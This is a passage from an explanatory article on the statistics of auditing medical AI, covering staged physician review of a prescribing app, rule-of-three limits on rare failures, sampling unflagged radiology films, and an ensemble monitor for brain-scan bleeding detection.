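If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, reviewers checking n cases would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The upper limit is therefore about 3% after 100 patients with no failures, and 0.6% after 500. Legion's two review stages cover 1,250 requests in total, so finding no failures in them would lower the limit to 0.24%.

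Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested the app on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If the app had failed on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.03%. But that figure would apply to the pilot only if the test cases resembled those of the people who sign up for the app. They might not, since anyone who pays $4.99 a month can send in a photo of a rash.

Nolla's agreement target can't rule out a rare failure either. At 95% agreement, the physicians can disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions. If all five patients had the same unfamiliar skin condition, the app could be wrong in every case of that condition and still pass. Someone should therefore read the disagreements as well as count them. Doctronic does this by giving each disagreement a risk rating. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,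 written about three months into the pilot, says the reported disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

The early stages are much better at finding common failures. If the app made a serious mistake with 5% of patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 would be 0.6%. During the first stage, a physician can also stop such a mistake before it reaches the patient. But the first two stages may last only four and eight weeks, so they could end before a slow side effect appears.

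After these stages, detecting rare failures depends on the monthly sample. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is seriously wrong. A 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. Over a year there would be 12 such failures, and the chance of the samples missing all of them is 0.9^12, or about 28%. Nolla's review of every reported side effect should find some of the failures the samples miss, if patients notice and report them.

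The count should start again when the app's patients, drugs or software change. Fadul hopes to offer the app from the age of 13, but 500 adults without a failure provide little evidence about teenagers. Doctronic's pilot already does this for drugs by requiring physicians to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. The state also expects companies to publish regular reports that give a pilot's current phase and the dates it changed phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

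The hospital group could use similar stages. Radiologists might read the first 3,000 films that the model would report as normal without review, recording their own readings before they see the model's. If they found no dangerous misses, the upper limit on the rate of such misses would be 0.1%. The 36 unseen films that the detector is expected to miss make up only 0.04% of unflagged films, so the 3,000 would still have about a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

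### Auditing the films that nobody has read

Once the model reports films on its own, the group has to check that it is still safe to let it do so. The 5,021 flagged films that radiologists read anyway are not enough to judge this, because they include only the cases the detector caught. If the radiologists find 24 unseen diseases among them, the detector may have missed two others, 36 or 200.

Hospitals often monitor an AI tool by comparing its answers with radiologists' reports, according to Brady and colleagues. This works because a radiologist reads every film. When the model decides alone, there is no second reading to compare, so the group has to have radiologists read a random sample of the unflagged films. Brady and colleagues suggest this kind of spot check for autonomous systems.

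Suppose the group re-reads 1,000 of the 94,979 unflagged films in a year. The chance that the sample includes none of the 36 unseen ones is:

(1 − 36/94,979)^1,000 ≈ 68%

So about two times out of three, the auditors would have no chance of finding the problem. By the rule of three, an audit of 1,000 films with no misses is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about 285 misses a year. To rule out a rate as high as 36 in 94,979, the group would need:

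3 / (36/94,979) ≈ 7,900 re-reads without a miss

The radiologists can review 30 films a day, and about 14 of those are flagged. If they used the other 16 reviews for the audit, 7,900 re-reads would take about 16 months. By then the group might have new scanners or different patients, and the oldest results would no longer reflect how the system was performing.

Even a safer system might fail this test. If the detector missed only 18 unseen films a year, the chance of 7,900 re-reads without a miss would still be about 22%. A single miss would raise the upper limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, but it would not prove that the system was dangerous. The group should decide before the audit how many misses would lead it to review more films or suspend automatic reports.

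The calculation also assumes that the radiologists re-reading cases recognise every unseen disease. If they recognised only half, the upper limit would double to 6/n, and the group would need about 15,800 re-reads. Radiologists should at least re-read cases without seeing the model's answer, so that they don't repeat its mistakes.

Random audits work much better for ordinary errors. If the model is wrong about 1% of unflagged films, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten errors, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. That is precise enough to show whether the error rate has doubled or tripled since the last audit.

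### Making each re-read count

The group can improve the audit by sampling more heavily from films with higher novelty scores. In the earlier estimate, 30 of the 36 unseen films were among the 41,000 or so unflagged films with the highest scores. A random sample of 1,000 from these would include no unseen film about 48% of the time, compared with 68% for a sample of the same size from all the unflagged films.

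The auditors must still include some films with low scores, because the detector is most confident about them. For example, they could re-read 2% of the 41,000 highest-scoring films and 0.5% of the remaining 54,000, or about 1,090 in total. Each miss in the upper group would then represent about 50 in the full set, and each miss in the lower group about 200. Without these weights, the estimated total number of misses would be misleading.

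Radiologists can check many more films against patients' later records than they can re-read. If a patient with a "normal" report returns within three months with a serious lung disease, a radiologist can look at the first film again. Brady and colleagues recommend comparing a model's output with later scans and health records where possible. This method is slow, and it misses patients who go to another hospital or never return. But it can reveal a disease that the first re-reader would also have overlooked.

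Other checks don't require a diagnosis. Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to watch for changes in equipment, scanning methods and patients, any of which can make a model less accurate. They also recommend tracking cases that the software fails to process. If films from one clinic never reach the model, samples of the flagged and unflagged films will not include them.

### Monitoring the model with five others

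An audit finds errors after patients have received their reports. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford method that checks each answer as the model gives it. When a commercial program looks for bleeding in a brain scan, five other models perform the same task on the same scan. The doctor can have more confidence in the program's answer if most of the five agree with it, and should look more closely if few do. The method needs no access to the program's inner workings, so a hospital can use it with a product it has bought.

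The researchers tested the method on 2,919 scans, with an FDA-cleared program and an open-source one. For scans that showed bleeding, it improved accuracy by up to 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on fewer than 1%. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that in 4% of cases the method did not detect that the main program was wrong. If that means 4% of all scans, the method missed about 117 errors. If the program was wrong on a tenth of scans, the method would then have missed 40% of its errors, so a hospital should ask what share of all errors the method missed.

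The method's value also depends on how common the disease is. Among scans without bleeding, it had a net benefit at the rates of bleeding typical of emergency departments. At the lower rates found among other patients, the burden of extra reviews outweighed the small gain in accuracy. The hospital group would have the same problem with a rare disease, because nearly every alarm would flag a film the model had read correctly.

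A more serious weakness is that the five models can share a mistake. If each missed a particular kind of bleeding 10% of the time and their errors were independent, three or more would miss the same case less than 1% of the time. But if none of them had seen a disease in training, they might all confidently call it "normal". Their agreement would make the doctor trust the wrong answer more, so for the film with the unknown disease, the monitor could be worse than no monitor. The hospital group could train some of the five on films from other hospitals, which would help with diseases those hospitals had seen, but not with one that was new to all of them.
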